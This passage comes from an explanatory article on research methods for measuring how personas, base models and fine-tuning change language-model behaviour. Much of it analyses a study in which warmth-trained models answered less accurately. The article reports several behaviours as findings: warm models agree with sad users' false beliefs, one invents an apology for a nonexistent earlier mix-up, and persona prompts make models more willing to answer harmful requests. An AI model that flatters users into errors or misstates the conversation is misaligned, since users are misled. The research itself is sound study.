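| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

A researcher who used only names in the system prompt could have reported that the models treat groups almost equally, but explicit statements would have shown bias nearly everywhere. Real conversations are probably the most realistic cue, but another cue produced exactly the same group differences in only two of their nine cases. Some effects reversed depending on the cue. Earlier conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users, while explicit statements did the opposite on the personal disputes and the political writing task.

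Counts of significant results don't show how large the differences were, and the cues differ in more than explicitness. For example, Weeber and colleagues did not control the topics of the earlier conversations, and a name is a much weaker signal of being non-binary than an explicit statement. They also suspect that a model treats "I am a woman" as a request to tailor the answer, since the user would otherwise have little reason to mention it. These problems make it hard to say which cue gives the "true" effect of gender, and they support the researchers' advice to use several cues.

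Researchers don't agree on a standard persona cue. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies in *Whose Personae?* and found five main types of cue: "I am" statements, "You are" statements, lists of preferences, real conversations and survey records. Two studies of nominally the same persona may therefore use different treatments.

### Prompted personas wear off

The effect of a persona prompt also depends on when the researcher measures it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They ran conversations of more than 100 rounds and inserted test questions at ten evenly spaced points. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as planning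 a trip to Lyon.

The model kept to its personas less as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was faster when the user was asking for practical help. Its answers became more like those it gave without a persona. At the start, the two sets of answers were easy to distinguish using a tool that finds distinctive word patterns, but by the last round the tool found 41% fewer such patterns. The model's context limit can't explain this, since every conversation fitted comfortably within it.

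Other effects of the persona faded with it. Models with a persona were initially more willing to answer harmful requests than models without one, but this gap narrowed as the conversation went on. At the start of an interview in which Gemma 3 27B played Lestat, the model answered a question about killing someone painfully, but it refused the same question after 102 rounds.

A six-point effect of Clara's prompt on the first question might therefore be two points by the hundredth. The comparison model needs an equally long conversation, because length has its own effect. In the conversations about practical tasks, even models without a persona eventually got worse at following general instructions.

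Models do not always return to the Assistant if left alone. In the case Lambert describes, a long conversation with a distressed user drew the model away from the Assistant. The history of a conversation seems to be another source of evidence about which character is speaking. In the practical conversations, the requests give Lestat few occasions to act like a vampire.

### Controls for prompt experiments

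A researcher needs to estimate how much results change when only the wording changes. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant" and with a prompt that assigned no persona. In all seven models, scores varied less across the 30 control wordings than across the personas, and on the tests of accuracy and bias the control wordings mostly scored close to the prompt without a persona. The largest gap was 38.56 percentage points, between the personas "asexual person" and "person with fascism ideology" on TruthfulQA in GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had the smallest gap between its best and worst personas, at 4.58 points.

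This is a useful control, but it doesn't show that each persona's score reflects its meaning. The best and worst of 162 prompts will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of 30, even if both sets are equally variable. "Helpful assistant" may also be an unusually stable phrase, since so many developers use it to describe the default character. Luz de Araujo and Roth found very different refusal rates for personas that mean the same thing, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person", so the personas need to be reworded as well.

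Clara's experiment could include several controls at once. In these invented results, the last three prompts are the same length, and each percentage is an average over many wordings.

| Prompt | Questions wrong | What it rules out if Clara still does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 12% | An unlucky wording of the instruction |
| Paragraph about the clinic's history | 14% | The extra text alone |
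| Clara with a home town and favourite colour, but no stated manner | 15% | Having any assigned identity |
| Clara, gentle and caring | 18% | |

Of the original six points, two appear with any extra paragraph and one more appears with an assigned identity. The remaining three can be attributed to Clara's gentle manner and whatever the model infers from it. This subtraction is approximate, since a paragraph about the clinic's history might be more or less distracting than a paragraph about a person. The irrelevant attributes are worth including because *Principled Personas* found that such details can lower performance by themselves.

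Using several cues can help rule out another explanation, that the three points come from one particular way of introducing Clara. The researcher could describe her in the system prompt or the user's message, or show earlier answers she supposedly gave. If the difference between gentle Clara and Clara without a stated manner stays near three points each time, it is unlikely to come from the system prompt alone.

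Both of these Claras are characters, so comparing them doesn't require a persona-free condition. The comparison can't show what the model would do without any character, but a researcher testing whether gentleness causes medical errors doesn't need to know that.

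## Can a base model serve as the version without a persona?

Comparing two versions of Clara can't show what the Assistant itself contributes. To find that out, a researcher might compare the finished model with its base model, which hasn't been trained to be the Assistant. Developers of open models often publish both, so anyone can give them the same text. The two share all their pre-training, so any difference between them, apart from chance, comes from post-training.

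A difference between a base model and its post-trained version doesn't show that the Assistant persona caused it. Post-training changes many things besides character, and the base model isn't free of personas, since it can take on many characters.

### What post-training changes besides character

Suppose a base model gets 30% of the medical questions wrong and the finished Assistant gets 12% wrong. Perhaps the Assistant is a more careful character, but other differences could produce the same gap or distort it:

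- A base model may not answer in the expected form. If it follows a question with another question, a program looking for a letter from A to D counts an error. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts in models and people, took two measures to avoid penalising base models for this.
- It may not follow instructions. Given Clara's paragraph, it might write more about Clara instead of answering as her. A researcher could mistake the lack of any effect for evidence that only a trained Assistant is susceptible to personas.
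- It has had little or no training in when to refuse. If the researcher counts refusals as errors, the Assistant looks less accurate. If the researcher leaves them out, it may look more accurate, because it has skipped the awkward questions.
- It is less reliable at using what it knows. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt and one post-trained version 93%. Given 16 attempts, both solved at least 94% of the problems.

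Post-training also changes how well a model uses its prompt. In a test of recall for information given in context, the first stage of post-training reduced one Olmo 2 model's failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 (*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, 2026). A model that recalls Clara's description better will probably play her better, even if its default character is no different.

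Post-trained models also give less varied answers. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, the final versions of two Olmo 3 models had lost about two thirds of the base model's variety in meaning. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, but a researcher could easily attribute the whole loss to the persona. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

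Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found another change that could be mistaken for a trait. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. When the prompt stated how common AI texts were, the base models adjusted their answers less than that information warranted, and most post-trained models adjusted theirs more than it warranted. The larger adjustment could look like the behavior of a character that trusts whatever the user says.

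The post-trained models were also worse on average at telling the two kinds of text apart. But in a second test, on whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers of several base models that had done badly. A researcher therefore can't correct for differences in skill by subtracting a single general improvement.

A small amount of data can cause such changes. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it now tended to give the opposite of the correct answer. Post-training data can contain millions of examples, so a few thousand that have nothing to do with character could cause a difference that a researcher attributes to the Assistant.

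### Many characters, not none

A bare question gives a base model no information about who is answering. The question could come from a nursing exam, a web forum or a thriller, and the likely continuation differs in each. The 30% error rate is therefore something like an average over many possible writers, only some of whom know medicine.

Researchers usually have to add something to a base model's prompt to get usable answers, and whatever they add makes some of the writers the model can imitate more likely than others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave base models three worked examples because the models tend to be unstable when asked directly. It used two versions of the examples with the same content, one with lists and other formatting and one without. This helps separate the effect of format from that of content, but the unformatted examples still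 suggest a certain kind of writer, presumably a knowledgeable and obliging one.

With enough examples, the base model acquires the persona it was supposed to lack. Marks and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Researchers have also found that base models contain the Assistant Axis, an activation direction associated with the Assistant.

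Some base models have also been trained on instructions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of instruction data in the later phase of Olmo 2's base training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who developed its successor, write in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the base model for post-training. They also published copies of the model from before that later phase of base training. Those copies are a better choice for an experimenter who wants a model trained only to predict ordinary text, though ordinary web pages may also contain conversations with chatbots.

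### Comparing one training stage at a time

A partial remedy is to compare successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Few developers release a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, but *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names the Olmo family as an exception. For Olmo 3, researchers can download the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO, a form of preference fine-tuning) and after reinforcement learning. If warm answers first appear after DPO, supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce them.

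Each training stage still changes many things at once. The supervised stage for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, used about 2.15 million prompts, including roughly 302,000 from real chatbot conversations, 270,000 on maths, 228,000 on using software tools and 110,000 on safety. Another 69 were labelled "Hardcoded", presumably for questions about the model's own identity.

Comparing the base model with "Instruct SFT" (for supervised fine-tuning) also spans two rounds of supervised training rather than one, each with more than two million examples. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct from a version that had already trained on long reasoning examples, because this raised an early Instruct model's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8.

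Models learn more from DPO than preferences about tone. In many of Olmo 3 Instruct's training pairs, the better answer came from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model, which creates the same problem as in Maiya and colleagues' character training. The developers limited the difference in length between the answers in chat pairs. They chose the final DPO checkpoint partly by "vibe tests", in which they tried out candidate models and judged the responses. A developer's taste in character can influence the model this way even if it appears nowhere in the training data.

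The same method can also have different effects with different data. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, measured by Karouzos and colleagues across 15 tasks. Think is the Olmo 3 version that reasons at length before answering.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
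| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Someone who studied only Think would blame supervised fine-tuning for nearly all of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues suspect this is because just two other models wrote Think's training answers for that stage. Versions that skipped the first two stages and used only reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average, so post-training doesn't inevitably cause the loss.

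A published checkpoint is also the result of a single training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated Olmo 2's published post-training recipe with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the data. The resulting models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A difference in refusals between two checkpoints may therefore partly reflect chance.

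### Measuring how training changes persona effects

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring how much each model's answers change when the persona changes. Each persona was one short statement about the person answering, such as "You accept moderate risk". The statements covered 57 attributes, including age, occupation, sleep quality and risk tolerance. After the statement, each prompt gave a situation and a choice between A and B.

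Zhou and colleagues compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pair made up of a base model and its post-trained version. Both models received the same text with the same four examples. The researchers measured the probabilities each model gave to A and B, so they could score a base model even if it would have rambled in a written answer.

For model m, question q and persona prompt P, the log odds of choosing A are

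z_m(q, P) = log p_m(A | q, P) − log p_m(B | q, P)

The persona effect is the change in these log odds when one attribute takes value i instead of value j:

d_m(q) = z_m(q, P_i) − z_m(q, P_j)

In this invented example, A is taking a job at a start-up, B is keeping a safe job, and each cell gives the probability of choosing A.

| Model | Bold persona | Cautious persona | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
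| Base | 80% | 50% | 1.39 |
| Post-trained | 94% | 50% | 2.75 |

In the base model, the bold persona's log odds are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the cautious persona's are zero, so the persona effect is 1.39. Post-training roughly doubled this effect, so the gain (the effect after training divided by the effect before) is about 2. If training had raised both personas' log odds of favouring start-ups by the same amount, the effect would have stayed at 1.39. A general shift towards one answer therefore doesn't confound the gain.

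Now suppose changing the persona's gender moves the base model from 50% to 60%, but the post-trained model only from 50% to 55%. Training has halved the gender effect, so no single multiplier describes how it changed the effects of both attributes.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. Their simpler rule used the same gain for all persona effects in a model pair. The detailed rule used a separate gain for each attribute in each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements), 171 gains in all. They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, because the detailed rule can always fit the original questions at least as well as the simpler one. The detailed rule has no advantage if training makes a model uniformly more confident, because that would multiply every effect by the same amount.

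Training changed some effects more than others. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations in Olmo 3 but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of question. Separate gains predicted the new questions better than a single multiplier in six of the seven pairs, though the difference was statistically significant only in Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5. Only Olmo 3's result stayed significant in every check, including reversing the answer order and using the chat format. The improvement was modest, about 4% of the typical prediction error in Olmo 3.

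The stages differed more clearly. For the three model families with checkpoints after each stage, the table shows the squared error that remained with one multiplier, as a share of the error from assuming the stage changed nothing.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 | 63% | 31% |
| Olmo 3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

A single multiplier describes DPO much better than it describes supervised training, since DPO mostly seems to turn existing persona effects up or down together. A small change might be easier to describe with one multiplier, but in Olmo 3 the two stages changed persona effects by similar amounts. Olmo 3's supervised stage also includes the extra round of reasoning training, so we can't tell from these figures which round changed the pattern.

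### Predictable without being portable

Zhou and colleagues suggest that persona effects may be "predictable without being portable". A researcher may learn how training changed persona effects in one model and use that pattern to predict that model's answers to new questions, but the pattern may not hold for another model or prompt.

Each of the 42 possible tests used one pair's gains to predict another pair's results, keeping the pattern of the gains but adjusting its overall strength to suit the new model. These borrowed gains predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 tests, significantly so in 29. A more flexible version, which could also ignore the borrowed differences between attributes, avoided the significant losses but gave no significant benefit. Olmo 3's own gains improved predictions by 3.1 points (hundredths of the total squared effect), while borrowed gains added only 0.19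 points on average, even with the flexible method.

Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same Llama base model, but neither model's gains predicted the other significantly better than a single multiplier did. Different post-training apparently changed the same starting effects in different ways.

Persona effects measured in the base model were more useful. When multiplied by a single constant, a model's own base effects accounted for 62 to 79% of the squared size of its effects after post-training. Effects taken from another post-trained model typically accounted for 47%. This suggests that much of a model's response to an assigned persona is present before post-training, even though the Assistant persona is not yet the default.

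Rewording the prompt can also make old measurements less useful. The original prompt asked the model what it would choose, while a reworded version described a respondent in the third person and asked what that person would choose. In all six pairs tested, gains relearned after the rewording did better than the old pattern with its strength adjusted. Changing only the four worked examples made the old measurements less useful too, but by a smaller amount, and the old pattern still did better than a single multiplier in four pairs.

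Rewording also changed the measured persona effects when no base model was in the comparison. In Qwen3, the effects measured with the old wording accounted for only 28% of the squared size of the effects with the new wording, but multiplying them all by a single factor raised this to 81%. In Olmo 3, the figure was 70% with or without a single factor, and separate factors raised it to 75%. This means rewording mainly changed the strength of the effects in Qwen3, whereas it changed their pattern in Olmo 3.

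A longer persona also changes the effect of a single attribute. When Zhou and colleagues varied a trait inside a full profile of an invented person, its effect in the base models was only 2 to 10% as large as in a one-line persona. Measuring the effect of gentleness in a single sentence therefore gives little basis for predicting its effect within a page about Clara.

### Responsiveness and training

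Zhou and colleagues also warn against reading too much into how strongly a model responds to personas. They compared models' answers with real survey answers from Americans of different ages and sexes. In six of eight comparisons, the checkpoint that responded more to personas matched the survey answers less closely, but this does not establish that responding strongly to a persona makes a model less realistic.

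But the post-trained checkpoint was the more responsive one in all eight comparisons, so anything else that post-training changed could have caused the worse match. Adjusting each checkpoint's overall confidence to fit human answers removed nearly all of the disadvantage, which suggests that the probabilities were badly scaled. The adjusted models still weren't good substitutes for people. In a separate test, post-trained models got the direction of differences between groups right only 57 to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human respondents agreed 95% of the time.

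### What a base-model comparison can support

A base model is a sound control for measuring the total effect of post-training. It can also show whether an effect exists before post-training, which is one reason to use it as the control in a coin-flip test of whether models can predict themselves. If Clara's paragraph increased medical errors in a base model too, that would show the effect doesn't require a trained Assistant. If errors didn't increase, the result would be harder to interpret, because the base model might have failed to play Clara.

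The comparison can't show that the Assistant's character caused a difference. Even the gains that Zhou and colleagues measured apply to responses to assigned attributes, not to the Assistant's identity. Their method multiplies an effect already present in the base model, so it would miss an effect that post-training introduced, as character training might. To isolate the Assistant's character, a researcher would need two models whose post-training was identical except for the character it taught.

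## What does a pair of matched fine-tuned models isolate?

A researcher can make matched fine-tunes by fine-tuning two copies of one starting model on the same questions under the same settings. One copy learns Clara's answers, and the other learns answers without her manner. The pair makes a much cleaner comparison than a base model and a finished Assistant, but what it isolates depends on the answers the second copy learned.

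### Building the pair

For the Clara experiment, the researcher would go through these steps:

1. Choose one starting model, such as a published chat model, and make two copies of its weights.
2. Collect a few thousand ordinary conversations and leave the users' messages exactly as they are.
3. Have one writer, usually a larger language model, produce two versions of every answer, with the same facts but a different manner.
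4. Train each copy on its own version, with the same number of examples and the same settings, such as the learning rate (how much each example changes the weights).
5. Use the same random seed for both copies, so that they meet the examples in the same order, then repeat the whole pair with other seeds.
6. Test both copies with the bare instruction on questions that were not in the training data.

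Training both copies with the same random seed removes one source of chance differences between them, but not all. The copies are trained on different answers from the first example onwards, so small chance effects can still make them diverge. Measuring how much this matters requires training several pairs.

The grading is also hard to match, because a grader should not know which copy wrote an answer and Clara's answers are recognizable. One remedy is to have another model extract the medical claim from each answer and to show the grader only that claim.

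### Three possible controls

A sham fine-tune is a control that repeats the whole training procedure without the persona change, for instance by having the same writer reword every answer while keeping its original tone. It is modeled on sham surgery, in which the surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the repair. The control could also be the untouched starting model or a model trained to have the opposite persona. In these invented results, all four models get the bare instruction.

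| Model | Questions wrong |
|---|---|
| Untouched original | 12% |
| Sham fine-tune | 14% |
| Trained as gentle Clara | 17% |
| Trained as brisk Clara | 11% |

Gentle Clara's error rate is five points higher than the original's. This difference is the total effect of the training, including any damage unrelated to gentleness, and is the figure a company would want before releasing the model.

Subtracting the sham instead leaves three points. Both models went through the same procedure, so the two points that any such training adds cancel out. This is the closest of these subtractions to the training effect defined earlier, which also compares weights from the same procedure.

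The six-point gap between gentle Clara and brisk Clara measures the difference between two characters, not how much each contributes to it. The gap would be the same if gentleness added six points and briskness had no effect, or if briskness removed six points and gentleness had no effect.

The sham's training text leaves out Clara but still carries some character, so the researcher has to choose which. Training on the starting model's own answers would hardly change it, so that sham would not reproduce most of the damage that comes from learning someone else's text. Training on the original conversations brings in the character of whoever wrote them. Rewording every answer in a neutral tone matches Clara's training procedure most closely, but the rewording model's neutral tone is probably that of its own Assistant persona.

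### Training five models to be warm

The best-known experiment of this kind is the warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They filtered about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations collected with a sharing tool, then sampled equally from six types, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. This left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o was told to rewrite each answer as if the user's closest friend had written it, while preserving every fact and adding little length.

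Ibrahim and colleagues then trained five models on the warm answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. As a manipulation check, they used a score that compares how likely a text is, according to the small older model GPT-2, after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". All five models became warmer, mostly during the first two passes through the data, so the researchers tested the versions saved after the second pass.

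The test had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In the July 2025 preprint, warm training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 points.

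Ibrahim and colleagues also repeated the questions with added statements about the user, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and with a false belief about the answer. The table gives the rise in error rate, in percentage points, from the original to the warm version of each model.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
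| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

The preprint's abstract gives a rise in error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, which fits the worse conditions better than the typical one. On plain questions, only Mistral Small's error rate rose by more than 10 points. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, in which warmth training "can" reduce accuracy. The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), describes the result as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. That is a different quantity, since an increase from 10 to 13 wrong answers in 100 is 30 per cent more mistakes but only three percentage points.

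All of these figures compare a warm model with the original model before fine-tuning, so they measure the total effect of training. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four more checks to argue that warmth was responsible.

### Do the warm models still know the answers?

If training had simply damaged the models, they should also have done worse on general tests. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this with MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On MMLU, four of the five models changed by about two points or less, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. No model lost more than three points on GSM8K.

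Comparing these results with the errors on plain questions supports the study's argument. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most general knowledge, but its errors rose by only 0.3 points, while Mistral Small lost none on MMLU and its errors rose the most. If general damage caused the errors, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so its answers leave little room for conversational style. Training on any answers, warm or not, might damage a model's long conversational answers without affecting its choice of letter. The benchmarks show that most of the models kept their knowledge, but they don't show why the models used it less reliably.

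Fine-tuning might also have weakened the models' safeguards. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rates of the warm and original versions differed by at most two points. This makes a general loss of safeguards unlikely, but it is weak evidence of how cautious the models were with ordinary medical questions.

### Adjusting for answer length

The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Longer answers had slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. The scoring may partly explain this, because the grading model had instructions to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, and a longer answer has more chances to match. When Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for length in their regression, the effect of warmth fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

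Adjusting for length may not settle the matter, because training for warmth changed the length. The adjustment could therefore remove a real part of the effect, as with Clara's longer answers. Adjusting for the model's size or the choice of task doesn't carry this risk, since both were fixed before the warmth training.

Adjustment can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and warmth changes only how much the model writes about the hard ones.

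| | Original | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Short answers, 5% wrong | Short answers, 5% wrong |
| Hard questions | Long answers, 25% wrong | Short answers, 25% wrong |
| All questions | 15% wrong | 15% wrong |
| Short answers only | 5% wrong | 15% wrong |

Overall, the two models are equally accurate. But if the researcher compares only short answers, the warm model's error rate appears ten percentage points higher, because its short answers include the hard questions and the original's do not. Random assignment or a perfect match between the models at the start can't prevent this, because the researcher introduces the imbalance afterwards by selecting answers by length, which the treatment changed.

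In the real data, the adjustment was small because the estimated benefit of length was only 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the missing 143 characters account for about half a point. But if hard questions lead to long answers, this estimate will understate the benefit of length. If 100 extra characters prevented two points of error, the shorter answers would explain nearly three of the seven points. The adjusted figure is therefore weak evidence about how much of the effect passes through length.

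To learn what warmth does at a fixed length, a researcher can give the writer the same word limit for every version of the training answers, then check that the finished models also write answers of about equal length. A researcher who wants to know what happens when people use a warm model should leave length unadjusted.

### Missing refusals

Dropping some answers before scoring causes the same kind of problem. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from three of the four tasks and counted them as correct in the disinformation task. The original Llama 3.1 70B refused medical questions 633 times, apparently out of about 14,000 attempts, while the warm version refused 50 times. The warm version was therefore graded on 583 more answers, perhaps many of them to questions that were difficult or risky for the original to answer. If all of those were wrong, its medical error rate would be about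 three percentage points higher even with no change on the questions that both versions answered. In Mistral Small, refusals on the misconceptions test instead rose from 94 in the original to 261 in the warm version.

Some of those refusals may not have been refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues identified them by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI". If a warm model began an answer with "I can't imagine how hard this has been", the answer would match and be dropped from the results. Reporting right, wrong and refused answers as separate shares of all questions asked would avoid choosing which answers to drop.

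### Cold is also a persona

The cold fine-tunes are the most important check because they come closest to a sham treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B on the same conversations and with the same settings, but made the answers direct and emotionally neutral. In the preprint, the changes ranged from three points more errors to 13 points fewer. The table shows the share of plain questions that each version got wrong, averaged over the tasks.

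| Model | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.5% | 26.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 17.3% | 27.0% | 18.6% |

In the press release, Rocher and colleagues write that the cold models were as accurate as the originals, and that this shows "that it is warmth specifically that causes the drop in accuracy". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the published study, states both points more cautiously. It reports that the cold models maintained or even improved their performance, and presents this as support for the idea that warmth is the cause.

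The cold model's improvement complicates the stronger claim. The warm Llama's error rate is 11.7 points higher than the cold one's, but only 4.8 points higher than the original's. The other 6.9 points, more than half of the gap, come from the cold version improving on the original.

Let D be the change in errors that comes from going through this training at all, W the change that warmth adds, and C the change that coldness adds. If these effects simply add up, then

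warm − original = D + W

cold − original = D + C

warm − cold = W − C

The third equation follows from the other two, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. For Llama, D + W is about 5 and D + C is about −7. If training itself adds no error, warmth adds five points and coldness removes seven. But the figures fit equally well if training adds five points, warmth adds nothing and coldness removes twelve. A sham fine-tune would measure D directly.

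Coldness could plausibly improve accuracy by itself. The instructions for writing cold answers required concise messages that deliver information efficiently, as well as a lack of warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found lower reliability even after tone-neutral fine-tuning, so D may also be above zero.

A wrong answer from one of the warm models shows why a sham trained on the same conversations would help. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral Small apologised for "the mix-up earlier", thanked the user for the correction and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, and the test contained no earlier exchange. The apology may be part of the warm character, or it may be a habit the model picked up from the ChatGPT conversations, in which users presumably do correct the assistant. If it is a habit from the conversations, a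 sham trained on them would have it too.

Still, the cold models rule out the training procedure alone as the cause of the extra errors, since they went through it with little or no harm. Another possible cause is that GPT-4o changed facts while rewriting the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 220 answers, could still contain changes. The cold models make this explanation less likely, because Ibrahim and colleagues made the cold answers by removing warmth from the warm ones. Most factual errors from the first rewriting should therefore have carried over into the cold data, yet the cold models didn't get much worse.

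This argument doesn't cover changes that occur only alongside warmth. For example, telling a worried patient that everything will probably be fine is reassurance, but it is also a medical claim, and the cold rewriting would delete it.

The results for sad users are better evidence that warmth has an effect. If D is the same whatever the user's mood, it cancels out when the researcher measures how much sadness widens the gap between the warm and original versions. The gap widened from 4.8 to 11.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 9.7 to 20.8 in Qwen. With sad users, the cold version of Qwen stayed within about a point of its original, and cold Llama 70B was still four points better than its original. A character that avoids upsetting people explains these results better than general damage from fine-tuning does. Sadness also widened the gap in Llama 3.1 8B, but narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral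 Small.

### Warmth from a prompt

A warm system prompt avoids D because it involves no training. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B nearly the same warmth instructions that GPT-4o had received for rewriting the answers. They describe the results as similar to those of fine-tuning but weaker and less consistent.

This description fits Qwen, whose errors rose by 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama's errors fell by 4.4 points on plain questions. They also fell or stayed level with each of the eight kinds of added statement about the user's mood, relationship with the model or stakes, as long as the user didn't state a false belief. When a sad user did state one, Llama's errors rose by 3.7 points.

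For Llama on plain questions, warmth from training and warmth from a prompt had opposite effects. The prompted version may have been less warm, so the comparison would be more informative if the two versions had matching warmth scores. The prompt also adds a long text with several instructions, which could improve answers for reasons unrelated to warmth. Still, these figures don't support the claim that warmth has the same effect however it is produced. The evidence that warmth itself raises errors is fairly strong for Qwen, where both methods raised errors and the cold version's error rate barely changed. It is weaker for Llama, except with users who are sad and mistaken.

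### One training run per model

Ibrahim and colleagues report only one warm training run for each of the five models and one cold run for each of two. The study's regressions cover 439,960 answers, which makes the uncertainty look tiny, but collecting more answers from the same models doesn't show how a second warm training run of Llama would have turned out. It only measures the existing models' behavior more precisely.

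If training were as likely to lower errors as to raise them, all five models would get worse by chance one time in 32. But a generally harmful training procedure would also make all five worse. Treating each model as a single observation gives an average rise of 6.8 points on plain questions, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 14. The interval is wide partly because the models differ and partly because there are only five. The cold arm has only two runs, and cold training helped in only one of them.

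### What else needs to match

Two fine-tuned models can also differ in several less obvious ways. The simplest is that different models may have written their training answers. The models in *Open Character Training* were all trained on answers from the same teacher model, so they are easier to compare with one another than with their starting model.

*PersonaFactory* (2026), which uses invented personas to vary the style of training conversations, matches its models well. It keeps the users' messages identical and regenerates the assistant's answers under three conditions: no system prompt, a description of the user, and that description plus a matching persona for the assistant. It then trains two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, on each version of the same 100,000 conversations. Subtracting the second version's results from the third's estimates what the assistant's persona adds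 when the model writing the answers already has the user's description. The version with no system prompt is close to a sham control, though its answers still reflect the writing model's default character. In a smaller pilot, adding the assistant's persona raised the median answer length only from 266 to 271 words, so length is unlikely to explain much of the difference there.

A persona study may also change both sides of the conversation. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reuses the warm rewriting method of Ibrahim and colleagues on conversations from the same source, and adds versions in which the user is less agreeable. Its main experiment has these three arms, all trained with shared settings:

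| | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original user messages | | Warmth only |
| Less agreeable user messages | User change only | Both changes |

The arm that changes only the user messages shows whether disagreeable messages matter when the answers stay the same. A sham fine-tune would fill the empty cell. With all four cells, a researcher could estimate the effect of warm answers separately for ordinary and disagreeable users, as long as the warm answers were produced the same way for both groups. In this study they were not quite produced the same way, because the answers to disagreeable users are also meant to calm them down.

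Another difference is how far training moved the model. Neutral answers resemble what a chat model would have written anyway, so a sham may change the weights much less than Clara's training does. It would then underestimate the accidental damage. The researcher can measure the movement in outputs with

E[log p_new(y | x) − log p_old(y | x)]

where x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the new model, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to that answer. This is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new model writes things that the old one would have found unlikely. An opposite persona is useful here, because learning to be brisk may move the model about as far as learning to be gentle.

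It also matters where in the model the change happens. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trains models to show a persona on some topics and measures how often it appears on others. When training could change the whole model, the two rates often followed a regular relationship:

z(other topics) = a + b × z(training topics)

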